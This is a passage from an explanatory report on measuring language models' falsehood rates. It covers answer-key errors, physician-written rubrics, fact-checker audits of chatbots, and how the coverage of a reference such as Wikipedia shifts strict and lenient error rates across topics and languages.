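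The answer key has a measured error rate too, and that rate also depends on the reference and the rule. Requiring several experts to agree keeps one reviewer's mistake from counting against the key, but it also leaves a wrong answer undetected if most specialists believe it. On either figure, the key is too inaccurate to measure a very good model. If 18 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score 82 percent. The smaller set of vetted questions that FutureHouse released is more useful for measuring such a model.

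### Rubrics written by doctors

Many questions that people ask a doctor have no single right answer. HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced for OpenAI in 2025, uses rubrics instead. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to write 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A model acting as judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

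(points for all criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive points available).

In an invented example, somebody describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain started, and subtracts 8 for saying the pain is probably muscular. A reply that recommends an ambulance but says the pain is probably muscular, and doesn't ask when it started, scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13 percent.

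A rubric can assess advice and judgement, which claim-by-claim checkers such as VeriScore deliberately leave out. It can also penalise an omission, such as failing to mention calling an ambulance, even if every sentence in the reply is true. But a score that includes these things is a poor substitute for a falsehood rate, and only about a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy. The rubric also covers only what its writers anticipated, so if a reply includes a made-up drug and no criterion mentions invented drugs, the falsehood may not lower the score.

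To test the judging, the team had physicians decide whether replies met criteria that several physicians had earlier agreed were important. It then compared each physician's decisions, and GPT-4.1's, with those of the other physicians. Perfect agreement would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 overall and did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This is a good result for the judge, but it also means that physicians agreed with one another only moderately, even though they were reading the same reply and deciding whether it did something specific, such as recommend emergency care clearly enough, rather than diagnosing a patient.

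More physicians per reply would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but they would still disagree about what counts as "clearly enough". A more exact criterion, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance in the first two sentences", might remove that disagreement and would be easier to apply, but it would also fail some good replies.

### Fact-checkers and repeated questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to check chatbots with the methods it uses on politicians. Its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), describes how it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The team annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand, comparing them with benchmark answers it published with the report. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum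 seekers.

The annotators scored five qualities: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to apply the same editorial standards that it applies to public figures. Disagreements about a verdict therefore go to an editorial process, whereas SimpleQA drops the disputed question.

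None of the models repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive questions. But they presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Automatic checkers may well miss the second error. If a chatbot gives the English rule to somebody in Scotland, a search will find an official English page that appears to support it. A benchmark answer can specify that the rules differ between the four nations and that a good reply has to mention this.

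Asking every day also detects answers that change without any change in the facts. A single test on a Sunday could have caught a chatbot on a bad day, and one on Monday would have missed the problem. But repetition adds less information about the overall error rate than the number of answers suggests. For n questions, each asked m times, the answers are worth about as much as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

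independent ones, where ρ measures how alike the verdicts on the same question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Seventy days of 22 questions would give 1,540 answers per chatbot. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth only about 43 independent answers. An auditor who wanted a narrower margin of error would do better to ask more questions than to continue for another ten weeks.

The questions and benchmark answers are public, so anyone can dispute a verdict, but developers can also train their models on this material. Ordinary fact-checking articles pose a similar problem to some extent, because a chatbot with web search can find and repeat them. In an earlier trial, reported in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims and fake images both before and after the charity had written about them. Comparing the two periods is a useful precaution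 because a correct answer before publication shows that the model could find or work out the truth without Full Fact's article, which it might simply repeat afterwards.

### Why a list of false stories can't give a rate for ordinary use

Other fact-checkers start from falsehoods that are already circulating. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, each with a report explaining why it was false. The researchers wrote two questions per story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

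NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR checked whether each reply opened by rejecting the false story, analysed the story or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed replies that did all three as debunkings, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

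These verdicts concern the gist of a reply, not each claim in it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating *Le Point*. Six paragraphs in, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. The claim-by-claim method might count one or two false claims in the reply among a dozen true ones. NPR did not count the reply as a debunking, which seems right, because a reader who stopped early would have believed the story.

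Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use. That is true, and it limits what the result means. Let q be the share of ordinary questions that concern a story of this kind, f the failure rate on those questions, and g the failure rate on all others. Then

failure rate in ordinary use = qf + (1 − q)g.

The test measures only f, the failure rate on questions about such stories. If one ordinary question in 10,000 concerns such a story and chatbots fail on a quarter of those, then one ordinary reply in 40,000 contains this kind of failure. Nearly all of the overall failure rate depends on g, the failure rate on all other questions, which nobody can work out from the list.

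The list also contains no true stories. A chatbot that rejected every surprising story would get full marks, even though it would also deny real bombings. In medical terms, the test estimates sensitivity to false stories but not specificity. The researchers could fix this by adding true stories that sound equally unlikely, worded in the same two ways.

Failure rates vary widely between lists. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 10 pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time. Euronews (2025) cites a French newspaper's finding that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France 58 percent of the time in English but 31 percent in French. Euronews also presented an earlier NewsGuard audit as if it gave the share of all AI answers that are false, an easy mistake for readers of these tests to make.

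Language affects the sources a chatbot finds. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, when asked in Mandarin about a petition against Taiwan's president, cited a Russian state outlet for the claim that over a third of the population had signed. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and warned that nobody had publicly audited them. The two tests used different chatbots as well as different languages, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

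Still, a list of known falsehoods is a reasonable way to compare products on an important danger. NPR found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results to challenge the false stories, and that the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The test was fairly easy for ordinary results, which passed if the first page had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood.

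The list is hard to reuse, however. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company, and Google updated some of its replies. A second test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the products were no better at handling new propaganda.

### How often fact-checkers agree

If two competent fact-checkers would give different verdicts on the same claim, the falsehood rate depends on which one the auditor hires. Two studies of fact-checks of human claims indicate roughly how often this happens.

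Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact's verdicts on American politicians with those of the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two outlets rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found more agreement. In 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, they identified 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between the rating scales, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

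The adjustment probably explains part of the contrast, because a strict comparison counts ratings of "false" and "mostly false" from two organisations as a disagreement and a lenient one doesn't. The claims also differ. Snopes often checks viral rumours, such as faked photographs, while politicians choose words that are technically defensible. Two fact-checkers can agree on every figure behind a politician's statement but weigh its omissions differently.

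Even small differences in judgement produce this pattern. Suppose two fact-checkers score each statement from 0 (entirely false) to 100 (entirely true), the scale is divided into five labels of 20 points each, and their scores are usually within 10 points of each other. They might score a fabricated quotation at 2 and 9, and both would call it false. They might score a misleading statistic at 36 and 44, which is about the same gap, but one would call it mostly false and the other half true because the boundary between those labels is at 40.

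An auditor can remove many of these disagreements by splitting a statement into separate claims. For example, "The council halved the library's budget and closed it out of spite" combines a budget cut that anyone can check with a motive that may be impossible to verify. Merging the labels into true and false also raises agreement, but the auditor must then decide how to count "half true", which can change the falsehood rate more than the choice of fact-checker does. Publishing the middle category separately is better.

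Fact-checkers' agreement on clear falsehoods is also less reassuring if the model rarely produces them. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will likely be missing caveats, outdated rules and misleading emphasis, which fact-checkers agree on least.

### The case for deferring to experts, and the case against

Most auditors and annotators can't judge a claim about cardiology or medieval law, and a judge model with ten search snippets is not much better placed. Specialists know which studies other specialists have stopped believing, and can combine sources that each answer only part of a question. Asking several specialists helps further. If three are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 97.2 percent of the time.

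That calculation assumes that experts make mistakes independently, but experts in a field read the same textbooks and often trained under the same people. If all three learned the same mistake, the majority is no better than one of them alone. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them. The best gastroenterologists of 1975 would have marked the correct explanation as false in an answer key.

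Expert consensus is usually right, but answer keys can still contain experts' mistakes. When experts rechecked disputed labels in the ExpertQA dataset, they usually sided with the automatic verifier over the original expert label. Evaluators should therefore let a model or its developer challenge the key with evidence, and should rescore every answer when a challenge succeeds. This matters more as models improve, because mistakes in the key explain few of the points lost by a model that knows less than the experts and makes many errors of its own, but may explain a large share of the apparent errors of a model that knows more.

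Expert judgement is also slow and expensive. An expert panel can check a few hundred claims, but not the 300,000 outputs an auditor would need to certify a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. It is too slow to check most claims about the same day's news.

There is also no neutral way to choose the experts. Degrees and job titles are easy to verify, but choosing by them would have missed the former clerk in Marsh's town. Choosing people by how often they have been right seems better, but measuring that requires another reference standard. On questions that divide the profession, the choice of panel can determine whether a claim is judged true.

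Developers made many of the choices described here. OpenAI recruited HealthBench's physicians and SimpleQA's annotators. Google employees revised SimpleQA into a test on which a Google model came first, though the same model also came first on the original questions, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it. Full Fact wants auditors from outside the companies. An outside auditor could still use a developer's questions, but should have other specialists answer a random sample of them without seeing the key or the model's answers, and publish how often the specialists disagree with the key.

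## Poorly documented topics: when the reference is silent

Wikipedia has no article on most village churches, amateur footballers or town councillors, and the rest of the web often has little more. A checker will often mark a model's claims about such subjects *not found*. The strict rule counts all of these claims as false, and the lenient rule counts none. On obscure subjects, the choice of rule can therefore affect the measured falsehood rate far more than the model's truthfulness.

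### How coverage moves the rate

Suppose a share p of a model's claims are false. The reference documents a share a of the true claims (its coverage) and contradicts a share b of the false ones. Assume for now that the reference contains no errors and the judge makes none, so no false claim counts as supported and no true claim counts as contradicted. The claims then divide as follows.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Not found |
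|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | (1 − p)a | 0 | (1 − p)(1 − a) |
| False claims | 0 | pb | p(1 − b) |

Adding the last two columns gives the strict rate, and the "Contradicted" column alone gives the lenient rate:

strict rate = p + (1 − p)(1 − a)

lenient rate = pb.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 20 are false, so the true falsehood rate is 2 percent. The reference documents 60 percent of the true claims and contradicts 30 percent of the false ones, so the judge finds support for 588 claims, contradictions for 6, and nothing on the remaining 406 (392 true and 14 false). The measured falsehood rate is 41.2 percent under the strict rule, which counts those 406 claims as false, and 0.6 percent under the lenient rule, which counts them as true.

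The strict rate also equals 1 − a(1 − p), which is close to 1 − a when few claims are false. The rate then depends more on the reference's coverage than on the model's accuracy. If the developer halves the number of falsehoods in the example, the strict rate falls only from 41.2 to 40.6 percent. If volunteers instead write enough new articles to raise coverage from 60 to 70 percent, it falls to 31.4 percent with no change to the model.

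The lenient rate does depend on the model, since halving the model's false claims halves the rate if b stays the same. But b is often low, because a reference contradicts a false claim only if it contains information incompatible with that claim. An article that gives a singer's birthplace contradicts every wrong birthplace, but no article lists all the choirs she never sang in, so a model can invent a choir without contradicting the article.

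Some researchers leave out the claims that the reference doesn't settle and divide the contradicted claims by the rest. The result is

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a),

which is 1.0 percent in the example, half the true rate. It equals p only if a and b are equal, meaning that the reference is as likely to contradict a false claim as to support a true one.

### The same biographies against two sources

Amatya and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of this effect. They checked biographies of 489 people against both the web and Wikipedia, using the same automatic judge for both. The base model, before any of the five training methods, was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

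The average biography contained about 28 claims, of which the web supported 12.0 and Wikipedia 5.5. Precision, averaged over biographies, was 0.351 when claims were checked against the web and 0.140 when they were checked against Wikipedia, so the strict falsehood rate was 65 percent with the web and 86 percent with Wikipedia. The two sources agreed on about 73 percent of the claims. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, so most of the disagreements were over claims that only the web supported.

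We can compare coverage from these figures without knowing how many of the claims were true. The supported share is (1 − p)a, and p is the same in both checks because the claims are the same. Dividing 0.140 by 0.351 cancels (1 − p) and leaves 0.40, which is Wikipedia's coverage as a fraction of the web's. The researchers also found two fifths by direct count.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the program searched the articles. It split each one into 25-word passages and selected those that shared words with the claim, so it could miss a fact stated in different terms. When two of the researchers checked a sample against Wikipedia by hand, they confirmed only 78 percent of the program's "unsupported" verdicts.

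Two of the training methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the base model on web evidence and above it on Wikipedia, although only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Both methods produced somewhat shorter biographies, with about 24 and 25 claims, so they may have left out minor details that an encyclopaedia also leaves out. The source doesn't always matter this much. In a separate test, another method, FactAlign, improved on its base model by 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with a copy of Wikipedia.

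The judge in this study merged contradicted claims with those the evidence didn't settle, so its results give only the strict rate.

### An encyclopaedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a larger project, kept those two verdicts separate. It had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopaedia articles without searching for anything, starting with one on Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model marked links in each article. A program removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and the remaining links became the subjects of new articles. The subjects therefore came from the model, whereas in most tests researchers choose them.

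The team drew 1,000 of these articles at random. Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia article and with up to three web pages from outside Wikipedia and its copies. Those pages had to come from sources with a high enough quality score. The team had scored 133 domains, including those of Britannica, Reuters and the Library of Congress. Unlisted addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org also qualified.

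The program searched only for the subject's name, so that a false claim in the article couldn't bias the search towards pages that repeated it. This is sensible but probably lowers coverage, because a search for a footballer's name may not bring up the one page that mentions his schooling.

The judge's instructions included the line "absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and reserved the "contradicted" verdict for claims that conflicted with a definite statement. The judge still sometimes marked a claim "contradicted" when its only stated reason was that the evidence didn't mention the claim. These cases made up 2.3 percent of the verdicts initially marked "contradicted", and a program changed them to "not found".

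| Evidence | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Vetted web pages, same sample | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Vetted web pages, subjects absent from Wikipedia | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

An auditor checking GPT-5-mini's claims against Wikipedia could report that 1.2 percent are false, or that about 32 percent are, from the same verdicts.

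Neither figure includes the 433 subjects that have no Wikipedia article. If the auditor counts every claim about them as not found, and each subject yields about the same number of claims, the supported share falls to 39 percent and the strict rate rises to 61 percent. An auditor therefore has to decide how to treat subjects missing from the reference, as well as missing facts about the subjects it includes.

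The web pages covered more subjects than Wikipedia did but settled a smaller share of the claims about them. For 122 of the 1,000 subjects, the program found no usable evidence in either source.

Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4 percent with leading models' scores above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and attribute the difference to coverage rather than hallucination. Coverage must explain a good part of it, because every exam question has a documented answer and the model can see that answer among the options. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the claims in the 30.5 percent are false.

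### More obscure subjects

The number of links between an article and the one on Vannevar Bush is a rough measure of obscurity. Saeed and Razniewski sampled ten articles one link away and 200 at each distance from two to six links. The verdicts below use Wikipedia as the reference.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
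| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

From the first row to the last, the strict rate rises from 6 to 44 percent while the lenient rate falls from 2 to 1 percent. Under the lenient rule, the model seems to become more truthful as its subjects become more obscure. The 2 percent in the first row represents only about two claims, but even without that row the lenient rate shows no clear trend.

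Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That may be right, but a steady lenient rate doesn't establish it, because the lenient rate is the share of claims that are false (p) multiplied by the share of those that Wikipedia contradicts (b). The rate is 1.2 percent if 2 percent of claims are false and Wikipedia contradicts 60 percent of them, but also if 6 percent are false and Wikipedia contradicts 20 percent of them. Articles on obscure subjects are usually shorter, so b is probably lower for them.

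There is also weak evidence that the model makes more errors on these subjects. Among claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the average share it contradicted rose from 1.3 percent at two links to 3.5 percent at six.

Researchers often avoid obscure subjects when they design tests. *HalluLens* draws its long-answer questions from well-connected Wikipedia pages, partly because models decline to answer many questions about little-known subjects. *IUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how uncertain a model is, replaced web search with Wikipedia to make its checks reproducible. It therefore used only 50 of LongFact's 2,280 prompts, each about a subject with its own Wikipedia entry. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting falsehood rates are weak evidence of how frequently models make false claims about obscure subjects.

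### Ten claims about a conference

The articles and verdicts are on a public website. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the site, gives the example of an article on the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language technology. The judge checked ten of the article's claims.

| Reference | Supported | Contradicted | Not found | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
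|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 60% |
| Wikipedia and vetted web pages | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% |

The article looks very inaccurate when checked against Wikipedia alone under the strict rule. The web pages supported five of the six claims that Wikipedia didn't settle, so nearly all the apparent falsehoods came from gaps in Wikipedia. The lenient rate is zero in both rows and would have been zero even if the model had invented all six claims.

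The tenth claim is still unsettled. It may be false, or the evidence may be on a page that the program didn't retrieve. The example is favourable because a large academic conference publishes a lot about itself. The score for ten equally accurate claims about a village fair might have stayed at 60 percent or lower, however many vetted sites the program searched.

### Languages and regions

The language of the reference can produce the same effect. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) examined biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had written in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. The 32 biographies per language covered people who were well known or little known, at home or abroad. Native speakers checked the claims against a Wikipedia page in the same language and then against the whole internet.

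The last column below shows roughly what share of the claims not supported by Wikipedia were supported by the internet. It can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and language | Supported by Wikipedia page | Supported by the internet | Unsupported claims that gained support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 77% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 94% |
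| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% | 31% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% | 21% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% | 57% |

When its claims were checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4 seemed to state falsehoods more than three times as often in Bengali as in Spanish. When they were checked against the internet instead, the difference disappeared, and the strict falsehood rate for Bengali fell from 38.8 to 2.5 percent. The models are old and the samples are small, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

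Searching more of the Bengali Wikipedia would not have helped much. In a larger set of biographies, letting native speakers use the whole Bengali Wikipedia instead of one page raised the supported share of GPT-4's Bengali claims only from 72 to 74 percent. English Wikipedia was a better reference than the Bengali edition for all four groups of people, including those known mainly in Bengal or Bangladesh, though it was less accurate for these local figures than for international ones. The Spanish and Arabic editions were better than the English one for well-known local people, so an auditor who checks every language against English Wikipedia will miss some of the best evidence about local people.

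Vu and colleagues also tested an automatic checker, using the verdicts native speakers reached with the internet as the correct answers. In GPT-4's Bengali biographies, replacing the Wikipedia page with Google results cut the true claims that the checker rejected from 44.7 to 10.9 percent of all claims. The false claims it accepted rose from 0.2 to 1.3 percent of all claims. Only 2.5 percent of all claims were false, so the checker was now accepting about half of the false ones.

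Researchers also tried filling gaps in the reference with text that GPT-4 wrote from memory. This worked surprisingly well in Spanish and Arabic, but less well in Bengali. When GPT-4 also wrote the biographies being checked, however, this method only tests whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

More recent work suggests that the gaps between languages remain. *FactNet* (2026) is a database that links facts to the text behind them in Wikipedia's language editions, as they stood in November 2025. Five languages account for 63.4 percent of its evidence. When a subject had a page in a well-resourced language, the database's software found text for a given fact 79 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent in poorly resourced languages. Some of that difference may be due to the software, which has to recognise the fact in each language.

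Searching the web in the same language may not turn up the missing facts. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, reports that editors in languages with few resources, such as many African ones, struggle partly because they lack suitable sources in those languages. A search engine can't find a fact that nobody has published in that language.

Coverage can also vary by region even when everything is in English. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write sets of articles on the American civil rights movement and on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted about 11 percent of the claims in the first set and 23 percent in the second. It contradicted under 2 percent in both, with a slightly lower share in the second. The model would therefore look much less reliable on Dutch colonisation than on the civil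 rights movement under the strict rule, which counts unsettled claims as errors, but slightly more reliable under the lenient rule, which counts only contradicted ones.

*Better To Ask in English?* (2025), which tests models in Indian languages, cites several studies that found language models less accurate in languages with little training text. A low score in Bengali may therefore reflect a real weakness in the model, gaps in the reference, or both.

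### Unrecorded or made up

A claim that the reference doesn't settle may be a fact that nobody recorded there, or a plausible invention. Saeed and Razniewski mention both possibilities in the paper on their website and write that the evidence cannot show which is right. That is true for a single claim and a single reference, but comparing several models and references gives some indication.

The conference article and GPT-4's Bengali biographies favour the first explanation. When the checkers consulted a wider source, they found support for most of the claims that Wikipedia hadn't supported.

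But the Bengali results for Gemini Pro suggest that Wikipedia's thin coverage is only part of the explanation. Both Gemini Pro and GPT-4 were checked against the same Wikipedia, yet the internet supported only 57 percent of the Gemini Pro claims that Wikipedia didn't, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4. The figure was lower still for the small Llama model in the study by Amatya and colleagues, at about 30 percent.

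For 1,000 subjects that GPT-5-mini and the older Llama 3.3 both wrote about in the encyclopaedia project, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted roughly 10 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 17 percent of Llama's. The subjects and their Wikipedia articles were the same for both models, so coverage of the subjects can't explain the difference. Llama may have included more obscure details, but Wikipedia also contradicted more of its claims, so it seems more likely that Llama made up more of them.

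A *not found* verdict is therefore more likely to reflect a gap in the reference, rather than an invented claim, when the model is more accurate. By that reasoning, most claims from the strongest current models that the reference doesn't settle should be true, although these studies tested weaker models.

Claims that the reference can't settle are probably less accurate than those it can. Developers train models on much the same text that checkers use as evidence, so when the reference has little on a topic, the model has usually had less to learn from. An auditor who finds that 3 percent of the settled claims are false shouldn't assume the same rate for the rest.

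In the extreme case, the subject doesn't exist. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a model choosing its own subjects can invent some of them. No reference will contradict a biography of an imaginary bishop, so under the lenient rule none of its claims count as false. It can also be left out of the calculation if the checker scores only subjects with evidence. Some of the 122 subjects without usable evidence may be invented, though others are presumably just obscure.

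### Treating the two rates as limits

If the reference and the judge make no mistakes, every contradicted claim is false and every supported claim is true. The true falsehood rate must then lie between the lenient rate and the strict rate. Where it lies depends on the claims that the reference doesn't settle. Let u be their share of all claims and r the share of them that are false. Then

p = lenient rate + ur.

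For GPT-5-mini and Wikipedia, the overall rate of false claims is 1.2 + 30.5r percent, where r is the fraction of unsettled claims that are false. If 5 percent of the unsettled claims are false, the overall rate is 2.7 percent. If half of them are, it is 16.5 percent. Checking more articles against Wikipedia would give a more precise estimate of u, the share of claims that are unsettled, but would not help estimate r. Estimating r requires evidence on the unsettled claims from other sources.

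A wider reference narrows the range by settling more claims. In the conference example, the range shrank from 0–60 percent to 0–10 percent when the reference included the web pages as well as Wikipedia. On subjects with almost no documentation, the range can stay too wide to be useful to a buyer. This is awkward for an auditor, but a single figure would hide how few claims the check had settled.

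The limits are less reliable if the judge errs. In a check of the encyclopaedia verdicts, a human annotator disagreed with 4 of the 33 "supported" verdicts examined. If even one in 33 of the claims marked as supported was really contradicted, the rate would rise by 2 percentage points, which is more than the lenient rate of 1.2 percent.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic judges to check 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit posts. One judge marked 28.8 percent of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0 percent. Both marked the same 8.7 percent, and at least one marked 31.1 percent. The true rate could still lie outside the range from 8.7 to 31.1 percent, because both judges may have made the same mistakes, so the paper rightly notes that these measurements can't identify it. The paper treats the ranking of topics as more reliable,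 since both judges found the most unsupported claims in finance.

Each rule also gives developers a bad incentive if it is the only one reported. Under the strict rule, a model can improve its score by leaving out accurate details that few people have recorded, though users asking about a small town often want those details. Under the lenient rule, it can improve its score by replacing details that someone can check with details that nobody can. For example, it loses a mark for giving the wrong founding date for a church, but not for inventing a nineteenth-century sexton. If an auditor publishes both rates, neither method will improve both.

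### When absence is evidence

Sometimes the absence of a claim from a source is a good reason to think it is false. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the source would have included the claim if it were true. In terms of odds,

odds that an unsettled claim is false = odds that any claim is false × (1 − b) / (1 − a).

In the first example, p was 2 percent, a was 60 percent and b was 30 percent. The multiplier is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so a *not found* verdict raises the probability that the claim is false only from 2 to 3.4 percent.

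If a source records 99 percent of the true claims of some kind and never explicitly contradicts a false one, a claim's absence from the source multiplies the odds that it is false by 100. A claim that had a 10 percent chance of being false now has a 92 percent chance. For a very accurate model, whose claims start with a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance rises to only 67 percent. So when a model rarely makes mistakes, about a third of its claims that are missing from a nearly complete source can still be true.

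The formula puts rough numbers on two of the claims in Min and colleagues' study. If film pages name 90 percent of the actors in a film, the absence of Julia Faye from the page for *Cleopatra* multiplies the odds that the claim is false by ten. If biographies mention only 5 percent of their subjects' gifts to charity, the absence of such gifts from the page on Kang Ji-hwan multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. (The percentages are invented.)

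A source can also be more likely to contradict false claims than to support true ones. An archive of debunked rumours, for example, may cover most of the false stories in circulation but few ordinary true ones, so b is greater than a and the multiplier is below 1. A story's absence from the archive is then slight evidence that it is true.

Some lists are complete by design. If a model claims that somebody won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the official list of laureates doesn't include that person, the claim is false, and a judge should be able to mark it as contradicted. The judge in the encyclopaedia project couldn't have done so, because its instructions barred any inference from absence. That rule prevents many unfair verdicts, but it also helps keep the lenient rate low. An auditor can make exceptions by listing in advance which sources are complete and for which kinds of claim.

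In the formula, coverage means the share of true claims for which the judge sees the evidence, so it also depends on how well the judge searches the source. Vu and colleagues' automatic checker found support for 68.4 percent of GPT-4's claims when it read five passages from the Spanish Wikipedia page for each claim, and for 77.3 percent when it read twenty. Native speakers with the same kind of page found support for 88.4 percent. Misreading may explain some of that gap, but the page evidently contained much of the evidence the checker failed to find.

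Suppose the council in Helen Marsh's town keeps minutes that name everyone who proposes or seconds a motion, but don't record what councillors say in debate. A model claims that Marsh seconded the motion to close the library and that she spoke about learning to read there. Neither claim is in the minutes. If the clerk has read the minutes of that meeting in full, the first claim is almost certainly false, but the second is as likely to be true as it was before the clerk checked.

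## Contested topics: when good sources disagree

On a contested topic, a checker may find one reliable source that supports a claim and another that contradicts it. The verdicts *supported* and *contradicted* then both apply, and somebody has to decide how to score the claim. Such conflicts are fairly common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches turned up contradictory evidence for a quarter of factual questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

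Only factual claims raise the problem of conflicting sources. "The council was wrong to close the library" is a value judgement, and no reference can show that it is false. "Visits to the library halved in the five years before it closed" is a factual claim, even if the council and the campaigners publish different counts. Sentences about politics often contain both kinds, so a checker should separate them before looking for evidence.

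### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements come from unsettled science. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) use the example of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. One page they collected describes an observational study that found a 13 percent higher risk of cancer among people who consumed a lot of artificial sweeteners. Another reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, but that regulators around the world allow it. More research may settle the question, but an auditor has to score the claim before then.

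Other disagreements are over events or borders. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most governments regard it as part of Ukraine. Few people dispute either fact, but people do disagree about whether Crimea "is a territory of" Russia or Ukraine.

Sources can also disagree because they define a term differently. In one set of search results, the largest American university was the University of Phoenix by total enrolment, including online students, but the University of Central Florida or another university by in-person or undergraduate enrolment.

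Rules vary by jurisdiction, so two official pages can seem to contradict each other. For example, some American states require voters to show photo identification and others don't. Full Fact found chatbots confusing the rules of the different nations of the United Kingdom. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about US elections, has a separate stage for establishing the correct answers.

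Disagreements about definitions and local rules usually disappear once the claim is complete. "The University of Phoenix has the largest total enrolment" does not conflict with a claim about in-person students. Adding a date can also resolve a disagreement. Wan and colleagues found one page describing the collapse of Florida's panther population and another describing its recovery, and both may have been right when they were written.

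When a claim leaves out context, the checker should fill it in as the person asking would have understood it, not in whatever way makes the claim true. If a chatbot gives a voter the rule from another state, the answer is wrong for that voter, even if it would be correct with the other state's name added.

### One audit under six rules

In a hypothetical audit, a model makes 100 claims. Eighty are settled, and 2 of those are false. Reliable sources disagree about the other 20, even after the checker has completed those claims. Most sources support 12 of the disputed claims and contradict the other 8.

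| Rule | Treatment of the 20 disputed claims | Measured falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reliable source suffices | All 20 pass | 2% |
| Any contradiction condemns | All 20 fail | 22% |
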